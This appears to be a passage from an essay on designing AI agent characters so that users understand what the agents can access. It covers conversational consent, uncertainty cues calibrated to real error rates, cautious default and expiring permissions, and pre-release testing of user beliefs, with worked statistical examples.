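### A character that shows what it can do and when it is unsure

Babel and colleagues want users to give consent in a conversation with the machine instead of scrolling past an agreement. The machine would go through example situations, the methods it may use and the risks. For example, an agent could ask its new owner whether she thinks it can read a text message from her sister, then tell her the answer. This would take longer than tapping "agree", and some people would rush through it, but a wrong guess would reveal a misunderstanding before it did any damage.

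A character's answers about what it can access should come from the part of the software that enforces permissions. A language model can generate false answers, and a friendly character that wrongly told its owner it couldn't see her messages would be worse than one that didn't answer. If the permission system supplies the list of what the character can access and the character only presents it, the company can change the character's tone without changing the information.

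A character could also look unsure when the agent is likely to be wrong. How useful this would be depends on how closely the expression follows the agent's real mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does 1,000 tasks and gets 50 wrong. Its character looks worried during 40 of the failures and 95 of the successes. When it looks worried, the chance of a mistake is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%,

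and when it looks calm, the chance is 10/865, or about 1%. The owner can check the worrying tasks and skip most of the others. But if the character looks worried during 30 of the failures and 475 of the successes, the chances are about 6% and 4%. The owner would learn almost nothing from its face and would soon ignore it.

An anxious little face might also evoke the tenderness that made Lv's customers forgive cute assistants, and the owner might approve the task because she feels sorry for the character. A short, plain message beside it, such as "Check the amount before you pay", would make it clearer that she needs to act.

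### Cautious defaults

Many people never change a product's default settings, so the defaults often decide what an agent can see. Access to notifications, messages and payments should be off until the user turns it on for a stated purpose. Default permissions were among the points disputed in the Muse incidents, and a different mascot would not have settled that dispute. The character could also be off at first, as it effectively is for Dots users who skip setting one up. Users who enjoy a character could add one after seeing what the agent does without it.

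A time limit on permissions would address Lacey and Caudwell's complaint about short-term gains. If access to a mailbox lapsed after, say, 60 days, the owner would have to decide again after seeing two months of results. But an agent might lose access just before an important bill arrived, and people would approve frequent renewals without reading them. Companies could reserve expiry dates for the riskiest permissions.

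### Testing what users believe before release

Companies routinely test whether people like a character. They could also test whether people who see it have accurate beliefs about the agent. Before release, a company could run the same comparison of mascot and plain symbol, but ask people whether the agent they had just set up can read a message that appears as a notification, or spend money without asking. The right answers would depend on the permissions each person had granted.

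The study wouldn't have to be large by the standards of these companies. Suppose 80% of answers are correct with the plain symbol, and the company wants to know if the mascot lowers this to 75%. With one question per person, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, it would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

people in each group. (The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the significance level and the chance of detection.)

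The company should count overestimates of the agent's access as well as underestimates. Someone who thinks an agent can empty her savings account when it can't is also misinformed, and a mascot that corrected this fear without hiding any real danger would be worth keeping. If the mascot made people underestimate the agent's access, designers could move it, redraw it or add the missing facts, and then run the test again. They should also repeat the test whenever an update gives the agent new abilities, because users' earlier answers may no longer be correct.

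A company that profits when people grant access has a reason to ask easy questions, so outsiders should write or at least check them. California's independent audits of child safety offer a model. An auditor could ask a few hundred parents what they think an AI teddy bear can record and compare their answers with what the bear sends to its maker.
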